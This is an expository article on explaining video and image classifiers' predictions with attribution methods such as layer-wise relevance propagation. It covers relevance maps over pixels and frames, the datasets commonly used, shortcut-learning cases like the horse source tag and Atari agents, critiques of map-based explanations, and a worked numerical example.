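# Explaining a Video Classifier's Predictions by Input Pixels and Frames

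## What it means to explain a video classifier by pixels and frames

A video classifier is a trained neural network that takes a short run of video frames and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as sports or household actions. It doesn't give reasons for its scores. Attribution methods are one way to try to explain a prediction. They are applied after training, without changing the network, and assign each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. Most were first developed for still images. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) found that researchers had mostly applied these methods to video with little adaptation, and that they suited it poorly. Video adds a time axis, so an explanation also has to address when in the clip the evidence appears, as well as where in the picture.

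### From a block of numbers to a class score

A video classifier receives a video as a sequence of frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) introduced C3D, a network that recurs in the attribution literature. C3D takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, so one input holds 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers. The version for sports videos outputs 487 scores, one per sport.

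Layers of simple units called neurons lie between the input pixels and the class scores. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to get the highest score on labelled examples. A last step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so explaining a probability differs somewhat from explaining a score.

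Video classifiers differ mainly in how they combine information across time. A 3D convolution slides a small filter over the block of frames across height, width and time; C3D's filters cover three frames and three by three pixels. A 2D filter applied to a stack of frames merges them into a single image at the first layer, as Tran and colleagues pointed out, while a 3D filter's output still has a time axis. Because each 3D filter covers just a few neighboring frames, the network combines information from distant frames only in its deeper layers.

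A video transformer has no such restriction. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) describes TimeSformer, which cuts every frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, it computes how much each patch should draw on the others, an operation called attention. A clip of 8 frames at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,568 patches, and the computation needed to compare every patch with every other grows with the square of the number of patches. The version that worked best compares each patch first with patches at the same position in other frames and then with patches in its own frame, which reduces the comparisons per patch from 1,569 to 206.

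State-space models avoid pairwise comparison by processing the patches in sequence and updating a fixed-size state at each step, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. *VideoMamba* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported that, on 64-frame clips, its model ran six times as fast as a TimeSformer that compares all pairs and used a fortieth of the memory.

A model's design affects how its predictions can be explained. A transformer computes attention weights explicitly, so attribution can start from them, although the weights alone are not necessarily a faithful explanation. In a state-space model, the influence of one patch on another is only implicit in the running memory, and *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) has to unroll the whole recurrence to recover it.

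### Short clips from long videos

Networks of this kind generally accept a fixed number of frames, but videos vary in length. The standard solution dates from *Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Karpathy, Toderici and colleagues, 2014), which treated every video as a bag of short clips of equal size. Karpathy and colleagues drew at most 100 half-second clips from each video, or about 15 per cent of the average length of 5 minutes 36 seconds. To label a whole video, they averaged the network's predictions over 20 clips. Tran and colleagues trained C3D on five two-second segments per video and averaged its predictions over 10 clips.

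Convenience is one reason to use fewer input variables per example. *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2018) gives another: training can run through more iterations and learn the difficult structure of the problem sooner.

Every clip inherits the label of its video, so the procedure assumes that the label can be recognized from any clip. Anders and colleagues call this assumption the locality of the label information and note that real videos often violate it. The action that identifies the label may last only a few moments, or it may be recognizable only from events far apart in the video. A video tagged "soccer" may contain shots of the scoreboard, interviews, news anchors and the crowd, and a half-second clip of an interview is then used in training as an example of soccer. Some of what a network learns from such clips may be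 a shortcut, a rule that works on the available data because of an accidental correlation and fails where that correlation is absent.

The length of time a clip spans depends on both the number of frames and their spacing. At 30 frames per second, 16 consecutive frames cover about half a second. TimeSformer by default takes 8 frames, one from every 32, which cover more than seven seconds. Two relevance maps with a similar number of frames can therefore cover very different lengths of time.

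Clip training also limits any attribution to explaining the score for one clip. If a system labels a video by averaging over 10 clips, a map of one clip covers only a tenth of the evidence, and the maps of the other nine may differ.

### Relevance maps and frame relevance

Write x for the clip and f(x) for the score of the class in question. An attribution method gives a relevance score R(p,t) to pixel p in frame t, usually after adding up the scores of the pixel's three colour values. The relevance map is the full set of these scores, and researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the clip. In the methods that Anders and colleagues used, the scores divide the prediction exactly:

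f(x) = Σ R(p,t), summed over all pixels and frames.

The frame relevance R(t) is the sum of R(p,t) over the pixels of frame t. Dividing R(t) by the total for the clip gives the frame's relevance share, P(t). Suppose the score for "tumbling" is 12 and the relevance of the pixels in the last of 16 frames adds up to 1.5. The last frame's share is then 0.125, twice the 0.0625 that each frame would get if relevance were spread evenly.

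Definitions vary somewhat between works. Trędowicz and colleagues, for example, score a frame by a normalised average over its patches instead of a sum, and in their maps positive values mark evidence for the class and negative values mark evidence against it. In a signed map like this, a frame with strong evidence both ways can score near zero, so frame relevance alone will not distinguish it from a frame with little evidence either way.

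Even a correct map is hard to interpret for video, for two reasons. First, neighbouring frames are often near-duplicates. Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, points out that when scores measure what a frame adds to the others, redundant frames receive nearly equal and often uninformative scores. A quick movement may concentrate in one frame as much relevance as a long static shot spreads over ten. Second, a bright region may score highly because of an object's appearance or because of its motion, and Hiley and colleagues observed that a single map mixes the two.

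Methods for computing the scores fall into three families, and each goes with a different question:

- Gradient methods ask which pixels would move the class score most if one changed them slightly; sensitivity analysis, which squares the gradient at each pixel, is the plainest case.
- Backward decomposition asks how much of the score that the network actually gave came from each pixel, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) finds the shares by passing the score back through the network layer by layer.
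- Removal methods ask what happens to the score when one hides some pixels or frames.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between gradients and decomposition with a picture of a car. Sensitivity analysis, which uses gradients, shows what would make the picture more or less of a car, whereas decomposition shows what makes it a car in the first place. Removing parts of the input can give a different result from both. If two frames are almost identical and either is enough for the prediction, hiding one barely changes the score, yet a decomposition may give each a substantial share. Neither result is wrong, because the methods measure different things. Much apparent disagreement between attribution methods arises this way, which is worth checking before concluding that one of them has failed.

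### Justifying one output and studying a strategy

People want attributions for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is to justify a single output to someone, such as a surgeon whose software has labelled a step of an operation or an operator deciding whether to act on an alarm. The second is to study the prediction strategy behind many outputs, which is the regular way a network reaches its answers.

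A justification has to be accurate for the clip in question and usable by the person who receives it. These demands conflict. Hiley and colleagues note that explanations faithful to the model are often noisy and sometimes indecipherable, and that what a user needs depends on background, motive and the time available. They also repeat the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning that a map neatly outlining the salient object is plausible but may still give a false account of how the model decided. Someone who already expects the classifier to respond to the object will find such a map convincing whether or not it is accurate. Much of the early work on video was open to this criticism because, according to Hiley and colleagues, researchers often added visualisations as an afterthought, to support a new network alongside its benchmark results.

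Montavon and colleagues argue that one must verify that a high test score comes from a proper representation of the problem and not from artefacts in the data. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot's classifier that recognises "put-down plate". The classifier may rely on the look of the plate, in which case it will tend to fail when a hand covers the plate, or on the downward movement, in which case it will tend to fail when the user lowers something else. Test accuracy could be the same for both strategies, but knowing which one the classifier uses helps one predict when it will fail.

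Identifying a classifier's strategy does not require any single map to be very precise, because random noise largely cancels in an average over many videos. Anders and colleagues computed explanations for 1,000 test videos and averaged the relevance shares of the frames. But a bias in the attribution method appears in every map, so it survives averaging and looks like a property of the network. In VideoMamba's backward scan, for example, the patches of the first frame come immediately before the position used for classification, and Trędowicz and colleagues warn that such an arrangement can affect how relevance spreads over time. A claim about strategy therefore needs many clips, chosen without regard to how their maps look, and some check that the pattern comes from the network rather than the method.

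### The datasets

Which strategies are sensible depends on the data, and studies in this literature often use four datasets. Sports-1M, which Karpathy and colleagues assembled, holds about a million YouTube videos in 487 sports classes, including 23 types of billiards. Software assigned the labels from the text around each video, so some are wrong. A network that processed one frame at a time classified 59.3 per cent of test videos correctly, while the best single network that processed several frames at once reached 60.9 per cent.

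UCF101 is older and much smaller, with 13,320 clips in 101 action classes. The clips come from only about 2,500 videos, and Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, mention seven clips that show the same person brushing their hair. Their dataset, Kinetics-400, was meant to replace UCF101. It has 306,245 clips of about ten seconds in 400 classes, each clip from a different YouTube video. To find the right moment in a video, the team ran still-image classifiers over its frames and cut a clip around the strongest responses. Human workers then confirmed the action. This procedure favours clips in which the action is recognisable from at least one single frame. But Kay and colleagues note that a single image is not enough to recognise some actions, such as headbanging, or to tell dribbling a basketball from dunking it.

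In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) objected that one could often predict the labels of existing datasets fairly accurately from one image. To build Something-Something, they gave crowdworkers templates such as "Dropping something into something" and had them film the action with objects of their own choosing, so that the objects alone would reveal little about the label. The first release had 108,499 videos of about four seconds each, in 174 classes. Later work mostly uses the second version, Something-Something V2, whose classes include pushing something from left to right and pushing something from right to left. A single frame can't reliably distinguish these two classes, since the same frames in reverse order would show the opposite action. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame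 Subsets for Video Understanding*, pairs V2 with UCF101 for this reason.

Bertasius and colleagues tested two versions of TimeSformer with the same number of parameters. One compared patches only within a frame, while the other compared them across all frames. Comparing across frames raised accuracy from 76.9 to only 77.4 per cent on Kinetics-400, but from 36.6 to 58.5 per cent on Something-Something V2.

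Even 36.6 per cent is far above the less than 1 per cent expected from uniform guessing among 174 classes, so still appearance is quite informative there too. The figures show what is possible on each dataset, and a particular network may well use motion on Kinetics-400 even though it could do nearly as well without it. They still help in interpreting a relevance map. Relevance concentrated in one frame is unsurprising for a Kinetics clip of someone playing the violin, but for a clip of something moving from left to right it is a reason to check the network or the attribution method.

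## Cases in which relevance maps exposed an unintended strategy

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a batch of labelled examples kept out of training. The test set normally comes from the same collection as the training data, so if the pictures of one class carry an accidental mark, the mark appears in both. A classifier that relies on the mark will do well on the test, and researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which cue it uses. Its reliance on the mark may become apparent only when the classifier is in use and the mark is missing.

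Machine-learning researchers usually call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic. In 1907, investigators found that the horse was responding to the body language of whoever asked the questions. A broad enough test would in principle catch such a model. But Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that covering every variation of the input would take an enormous amount of testing, and that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. A relevance map can narrow the search by suggesting which variation to try.

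### The horse and the source tag

In their best-known case, they compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One used Fisher vectors, a design from before deep networks became dominant. It describes small patches of a picture by their edges, summarises the descriptions over the whole picture and over seven fixed parts of it, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC.

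The deep network was clearly better over all 20 classes, with a mean average precision of 72.12 per cent against 59.99 for the other classifier. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't. But the two were nearly level on horses, at 81.60 and 80.45 per cent.

In the LRP relevance maps for horse pictures, the deep network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on a small tag in the lower left corner giving the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test data carry such a tag because they come from the same horse-themed image website. Nobody had noticed this, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

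Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. In its relevance map, the relevance in the corner vanished and the rest stayed the same. The deep network's score barely changed. The Fisher vector classifier had also correctly scored a picture of a sports car on a green meadow as "not a horse", but its prediction changed to "horse" after they pasted in the tag.

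A count over the test set is consistent with the edits, which covered too few pictures to show how common the effect is. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the deep network's results hardly differed between the two groups. The count would be weak evidence by itself, since pictures from one website may resemble each other in other respects, but the edits avoid this problem because they changed only the tag.

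The relevance maps exposed an unintended strategy for boats as well as horses. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water in the lower part of the picture, and boats often counted as evidence against their own class because they covered the water. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To measure such reliance on surroundings, the team divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was usually much lower for the deep network, although that network also relied heavily on the surroundings for chairs, sofas and dining tables, which tend to appear together in cluttered rooms.

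Whether water is a shortcut for "boat" depends on what the classifier is for. Boats are mostly on water, so the cue would work well enough for sorting holiday photographs. The source tag is a clearer shortcut because it has no connection with horses outside this collection.

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the contrast between the classifiers to both their design and their training data. The Fisher vector method summarizes each fixed part of the picture separately, which makes it easy to learn that something in the bottom left corner goes with "horse". The deep network had already been trained on ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses without the tags, and only needed to adapt what it had learned from them.

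### Networks that play Atari games

The same paper examines networks that play Atari video games. Like a video classifier, such a network takes a short clip as input, in this case the last four frames of the game in grey at 84 by 84 pixels. It outputs one score for each possible action, an estimate of the reward to follow. LRP can divide the chosen action's score among the pixels just as it divides a class score.

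In Video Pinball, the network scored above human level, yet the maps gave almost no relevance to the flippers, the two paddles a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. In the recorded games, the agent never needed the flippers because it steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, often enough to control it but not so often that the game declared a tilt. It first sent the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earns an extra ball, while the maps highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, relevance shifted from the icons to the top left, where the agent then repeatedly bounced the ball through another pipe for points.

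A real pinball machine would tilt after a few such shoves. The Atari game allows them, though, and training for maximum score should produce this strategy, even though the designers hadn't intended it. What the map shows is also easy to believe here because the play supports it. One could have learned of the nudging by watching, though Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would take many more games to be sure that the flippers played no part.

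For Breakout they followed how relevance shifts as a network learns. The player in this game moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An effective tactic is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. The team saved a copy of the network after each of 200 stages of training and computed maps for all the copies on the same recorded frames. Using one recording matters, because a half-trained network would seldom reach a position with a tunnel in it. They measured the relevance of an object, such as the ball, as

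r = (relevance on the object ÷ relevance in the frame) × (area of the frame ÷ area of the object),

so that r = 1 means no more relevance per pixel than the average for the frame.

The ball gained relevance first, before the network could play passably, and the paddle followed a few stages later. Relevance on the tunnel began to climb after roughly 40 to 50 stages, at about the time the networks started to dig tunnels, and levelled off near the 80th. The curves are averages over six separate training runs. A smaller network, which returned only three balls in four, never showed this rise in relevance on the tunnel. Sensitivity analysis of the main networks showed no response to the tunnel at any stage, and its maps marked the area around the ball more than the ball itself. This fits what the method measures, because a small displacement of the ball would change the expected reward, whereas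 the gap in the wall is already in place.

This shows that tunnel relevance and tunnel digging appear at the same time. The finding is weaker than the one about horses because nobody moved the tunnel to test the effect.

### From single maps to strategies

A single accurate map may be enough to explain one output, for example by showing that the classifier called a picture a horse because of the tag in the corner. A claim about the classifier's strategy also covers the other horse pictures, including the four-fifths that have no tag. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, note that someone who looks at individual heat maps can only guess what part each plays in the model's reasoning.

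A person who inspects only a sample of the maps may also miss an artefact by chance. If a fifth of the pictures carry the tag, there is about an 11 per cent chance that ten maps picked at random include no tagged picture. If one picture in a hundred has an artefact, the chance of missing it in a hundred maps is still 37 per cent. Someone who sees the artefact once may also not realise that it recurs.

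Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a large number of maps into groups and leaves a person only the groups to inspect. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, in this study 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance inside each cell.
3. Link similar maps. Each map gets a link to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. Write w(i,j) = 1 if either of the maps i and j is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 if neither is.
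4. Put these numbers in a matrix W, put the number of links of each map on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W.
5. Use the eigenvalues to judge how many groups there are, and the matching eigenvectors to assign each map to a group.

The fourth step works because the number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups that have no links between them. For example, if four maps, A to D, have one link between A and B and another between C and D, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Adding a link between B and C changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. There is now one group, but the small second eigenvalue shows that it has two loosely joined halves. Real maps are rarely cleanly separate, so one looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called the eigengap. The team used a normalised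 form of L, which makes classes of different sizes comparable. They also plotted the maps on a plane with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other, but this only helps with viewing the groups.

The eigenvalues suggested four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horse images. In the first, relevance fell on a horse and rider. In the second and third, it fell on the source tag, in portrait and landscape images respectively. In the fourth, it fell on wooden hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The tag produced two groups because it falls in a different cell when the image has a different shape. SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance lies, so a person still has to look at each group, identify what its maps have in common and decide whether that is a legitimate basis for the classification.

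Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels. The deep network's horse maps formed a single group.

For aeroplanes, it was the deep network that used an unintended strategy. SpRAy revealed this after the team had missed it when inspecting maps of all 20 classes by hand. In one small group of maps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network accepts only square input, so the team had padded oblong photographs by repeating the border pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds a plain strip of blue, and the network had learned to use such strips as evidence for "aeroplane".

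They checked this by making the pictures square in other ways. For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise in the padding lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour and then sky blue. For photographs without an aeroplane, sky-blue padding raised the score. The effect was greater with padding above and below the picture than at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned from skies. Even so, most of the relevance in aeroplane pictures lay on the aeroplanes, which probably helped the padding's influence go unnoticed.

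SpRAy also works on sequences. Applied to about 95 seconds of Breakout, it sorted the raw frames into many small clusters but the relevance maps into only two or three, which matched phases of play. One covered the early game and another the final stretch, after the ball had got behind the wall. If SpRAy were applied to maps of whole clips, it might treat the same event as two strategies when it came early in one clip and late in another, because the event would fall in different cells. The two source-tag groups already suggest this problem. There are also simpler ways to pool maps. Anders, Montavon and colleagues averaged frame relevance over many clips and noticed that their sports classifier used the end frames.

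### What happened when researchers altered the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object to how readily researchers go from a relevance map to a story about what an agent has learned. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, and for only two of those the researchers had changed the input to see how the agent responded. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

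They propose testing an explanation by stating what else should be true if it is right, then changing the state of the game to check. Blurring or masking pixels instead produces screens that the game could never show, and the network's output on those screens may mean little. A Breakout screen with the wall of bricks moved sideways is still valid. The team used reprogrammable versions of two games and three kinds of map, none of them LRP.

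In Breakout, how strongly a gap in the bricks stood out in the maps depended on its position. The gap was prominent at first, which seemed to confirm the popular account that agents aim at tunnels, but if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the gap should stand out wherever it is. Shifting the wall to the left made the gap less prominent, and shifting it to the right made it more prominent. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not restore the pattern either.

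In Amidar, a maze game, the maps persistently marked the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it now and then or made it count down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so its play did depend on the score. But the maps looked much the same whether a change harmed the agent's play slightly or seriously, and the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map was only 0.04 to 0.27. A third idea, that enemies stand out more as they come closer, had little support in ordinary play and none when the researchers moved the enemies.

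The Breakout test is open to question because it checked whether the prominence of the gap moved with the gap, but not whether the agent still aimed there. An agent that had learned to dig and use a tunnel on only one side would fail the test while doing roughly what people said it did. The agents and maps also differ from those of Lapuschkin and colleagues, so the result does not refute their training curves, but it does limit what one can infer from them. Rising relevance on missing bricks at the edges of the wall means that the network responds to those places, which is less than having a general concept of a tunnel.

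The tag experiment meets this standard well. The map suggested that the tag alone could determine whether the classifier answered "horse". The team tested this by adding and removing the tag and checking the classifier's output, with a second classifier for comparison. The padding result has similar support, but the Breakout curves do not.

Relevance maps can also give people false reassurance. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied Pong, in which two paddles knock a ball back and forth. Maps of trained agents mark the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents played no better than random. They had learned to position themselves by the opponent, which follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their heights is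 above 0.99. The clue came from a different kind of agent, which makes decisions using a readable tree of rules about objects. Its rules compared the heights of the two paddles and largely left out the ball.

The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as relevant, but it could not show what the agent used the paddle for. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts. Because any unfamiliar screen might disrupt a network, even one that uses no shortcut, they chose changes that should make the games easier, or at least no harder, such as stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road. They also had people play 15 of the altered games. People's scores rose in 13 of them, while the agents' scores mostly fell. Among the networks that play directly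 from the pixels, even the type that held up best lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. Rule-based agents like the one that revealed the Pong shortcut did better, with losses below 30 per cent in 9 of the 15, but most changes to gameplay still greatly reduced their performance.

### A watermark that draws relevance anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) returned to the source tag, asking whether a map marks a watermark because the network has learned to use it or simply because a watermark is conspicuous. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks under three conditions. In the first, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats carried a translucent watermark, so it helped to tell the two apart. In the second, half of each carried it, so it did not help. In the third, there were no watermarks.

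The networks from the first condition learned the shortcut. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92 per cent on pictures with the same bias to 79 per cent when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks from the second condition stayed at about 89 per cent on every test set.

The maps did not reflect this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including the two LRP rules closest to the horse study, and compared the average relevance in the watermarked area with that of the whole picture. When a watermark was present, its area had about twice the average relevance, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The watermark received the most relevance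 in networks trained without watermarks.

These results seriously challenge the usual account of the horse example, in which LRP reveals the shortcut by itself. An auditor would have seen the watermark highlighted in the maps of a sound classifier. However, the study tested only one plain type of network on small pictures, and it discarded the sign of the relevance, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it counted alike. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more relevance when it was informative, but a difference that small would not help an auditor, who normally has one network and no matching networks with a known history to compare it with.

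In the horse case, the evidence that still holds doesn't depend on the relevance map. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier label it a horse, and the tag's conspicuousness can't explain that. The deep network's maps of the same pictures didn't highlight the tag, which adds some support, but the comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers' maps used different LRP rules.

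In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the shortcut produced the highest accuracy of any result when the test set had the same bias as the training data, so that score hid the problem. Testing on data without the bias exposed the shortcut immediately, but building such a test set requires knowing or suspecting what the shortcut is.

### Repairs and recent audits

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) proposes two ways to remove a known shortcut without deleting the affected examples and retraining from scratch, which would discard useful pictures of horses and, for a large model, take a lot of computation. The first is to add the artefact to examples of all classes and continue training. A tag that appears on cars and cats as often as on horses no longer helps to tell them apart, so the network has to rely on other features. The second leaves most of the network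 unchanged. It finds the direction in a layer's activity that separates inputs with the artefact from inputs without it, and inserts a step that suppresses activity along that direction. The paper also extends SpRAy to ImageNet and reports that both repairs considerably reduced the models' reliance on artefacts.

Another approach is to penalise the network during training whenever it assigns relevance to the wrong parts of the input. Anders, Weber and colleagues cite work showing that one can change a network's relevance maps almost arbitrarily without changing its predictions, so the penalty may correct the maps but leave the unintended strategy in place.

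Sometimes changing the input is enough to remove an unintended strategy. Different padding would remove the blue strips from the aeroplane pictures. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects available to their rule-based agent, which then learned to play with or without a visible opponent. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses artificially generated examples to break the accidental link.

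Clark and colleagues warn that correcting a network's response to a watermark could lower accuracy for no benefit if the network processes the watermark only to filter it out and identify the animal underneath. Their second group of networks, which was trained on images with watermarks on both animals, needed no correction.

Most recent audits deal with medical data, and more of them examine images or sound than video. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes shortcuts as common in safety-critical medical tasks, and notes that an evaluation may miss the resulting failures if too few patients have data without the shortcut. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), on clinical speech recordings, cites earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which a classifier detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 per cent accuracy from only the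 silent parts of the recordings, and so without using what the patients said. Removing the speech, which was supposed to matter, was enough to reveal this without a relevance map.

Audits of video classifiers on the scale of the horse study seem to be rare. Example maps are more common, such as those Trędowicz and colleagues show for two Kinetics-400 clips of "playing violin". VideoMamba classified both clips correctly, and the relevance lies around the violin and the player's hands and shifts as the playing goes on. In both clips, however, the first frame has the highest relevance. This could be a general tendency of the network, a feature of these clips or an effect of the order in which the model scans its input, and two maps are too few to tell which.

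## How a class score is divided among pixels and frames

Attribution methods can give different answers even for a network small enough to work through by hand. Take a clip of two frames with two pixels each. The pixel values are x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 in frame 1, and x3 = 3 and x4 = 1 in frame 2. Two hidden units combine them:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x4) = 4

h2 = ReLU(−x2 + 2·x3) = 4

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The class score is f(x) = h1 + 0.5·h2 = 6. An attribution method must divide this 6 among the pixels, and each frame's share is the sum of its pixels' shares.

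### Passing the score back with LRP

LRP starts with the whole score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Write R_k for the relevance that unit k has received from the layer above, and R(j←k) for the share it passes on to its input j. Two equations govern the exchange:

Σ R(j←k) = R_k, summed over the inputs j of unit k

R_j = Σ R(j←k), summed over the units k that j feeds into

The first is the conservation requirement, under which a unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it. If every unit conserves relevance, every layer has the same total, and the pixel scores add up to the class score, f(x) = Σ R(p,t).

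Conservation alone says little about the map. One could give each of the four pixels 1.5, or give all 6 to the first pixel, and the sum would still be right, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out. What makes a map informative is the rule for setting the shares. For hidden layers, Anders and colleagues used the positive-weight rule, usually written z+:

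R(j←k) = R_k · a_j·w⁺_jk ÷ Σ a_i·w⁺_ik, summed over all inputs i of unit k

Here a_j is the activation of input j, and w⁺_jk is its weight into unit k if that weight is positive and zero otherwise. Inputs that raise the unit's activation share its relevance in proportion to how much they raise it, and the other inputs get none.

In the four-pixel network, h1 has a relevance of 4 and h2 a relevance of 2, which are their contributions to the score. The positive inputs to h1 are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so its relevance of 4 splits in proportion into 0.67, 1.33 and 2. Pixel 3 is the only positive input to h2, so it receives all of h2's relevance. The pixels end up with 0.67, 1.33, 4 and 0, and the frames with 2 and 4, or one third and two thirds of the total.

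A 3D convolution is a weighted sum of inputs from several frames, so the same rule divides relevance between frames as well as between positions within a frame, without a separate term for time. When Anders and colleagues applied such rules to C3D, the map for a clip of tumbling highlighted the person's hands, especially where they touched the trampoline, and left the trees in the background blank.

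### Deriving the positive-weight rule

LRP's first published rules rested mainly on what worked in practice. Deep Taylor decomposition gives a reason for the positive-weight rule. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a chosen point plus, for each input, the slope there times the distance moved. If the function is zero at the chosen point, called a root, then only the slope terms are left, one per input:

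R(x) ≈ Σ (∂R/∂x_i at the root) · (x_i − root value of x_i)

Each term can serve as the relevance of one input. The whole network could be expanded this way, but that would require a slow search for a root close to the clip, the search might fail, and higher-order terms would absorb part of the score. In the 2015 paper, a whole-network expansion lost a large fraction of the score on pictures of paired handwritten digits. Expanding one neuron at a time avoids both problems.

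The relevance of h1 equals its activation, so as a function of the pixels it is R = max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x4). R is linear wherever it is above zero, so there are no higher-order terms. We can find a root by shrinking the inputs with positive weights by a common fraction s and leaving pixel 4 unchanged. Those inputs add up to 6 and pixel 4 subtracts 2, so R reaches zero when (1 − s)·6 − 2 = 0. This gives s = 2/3 and the root (1/3, 2/3, 1, 1). Multiplying the slopes 1, 1, 1 and −2 by the distances 2/3, 4/3, 2 and 0 gives 0.67, 1.33, 2 and 0, as before.

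The general case works the same way. Suppose unit k is active and its relevance is its activation times a constant, R_k = c·a_k. Shrinking the inputs with positive weights turns the unit off when s = a_k ÷ Σ a_i·w⁺_ik. Input j then moves by s·a_j, and the slope is c·w_jk. Their product is

c·w⁺_jk · a_j · a_k ÷ Σ a_i·w⁺_ik = R_k · a_j·w⁺_jk ÷ Σ a_i·w⁺_ik,

which is the z+ rule.

The derivation depends on two conditions. First, the unit must have a root on the path, which is certain only if its bias, the constant added to its weighted sum, is zero or negative. Montavon and colleagues recommend enforcing this during training, but an existing network's biases are already fixed. Second, relevance must be proportional to activation. This holds exactly in the small network, where the factor is 1 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. In deeper networks the factor varies with the activations, though Montavon and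 colleagues argue that it varies little because it passes through two nested sums.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, reject this foundation because relevance equals activation only at the last layer. Their objection doesn't fully apply to the argument in this form, which assumes only that relevance is proportional to activation. Still, the derivation is exact for one neuron and approximate for a deep network.

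It also leaves the choice of root open. If inputs may take any real value, one can pick the nearest root instead, which makes each pixel's share proportional to its squared weight. The four pixels then score 0.57, 0.97, 2.17 and 2.29. The scores again add up to 6 and none is negative, but pixel 4 moves from last place to first. It scored zero under the z+ rule because that rule chooses a root by holding pixel 4 fixed while shrinking the others.

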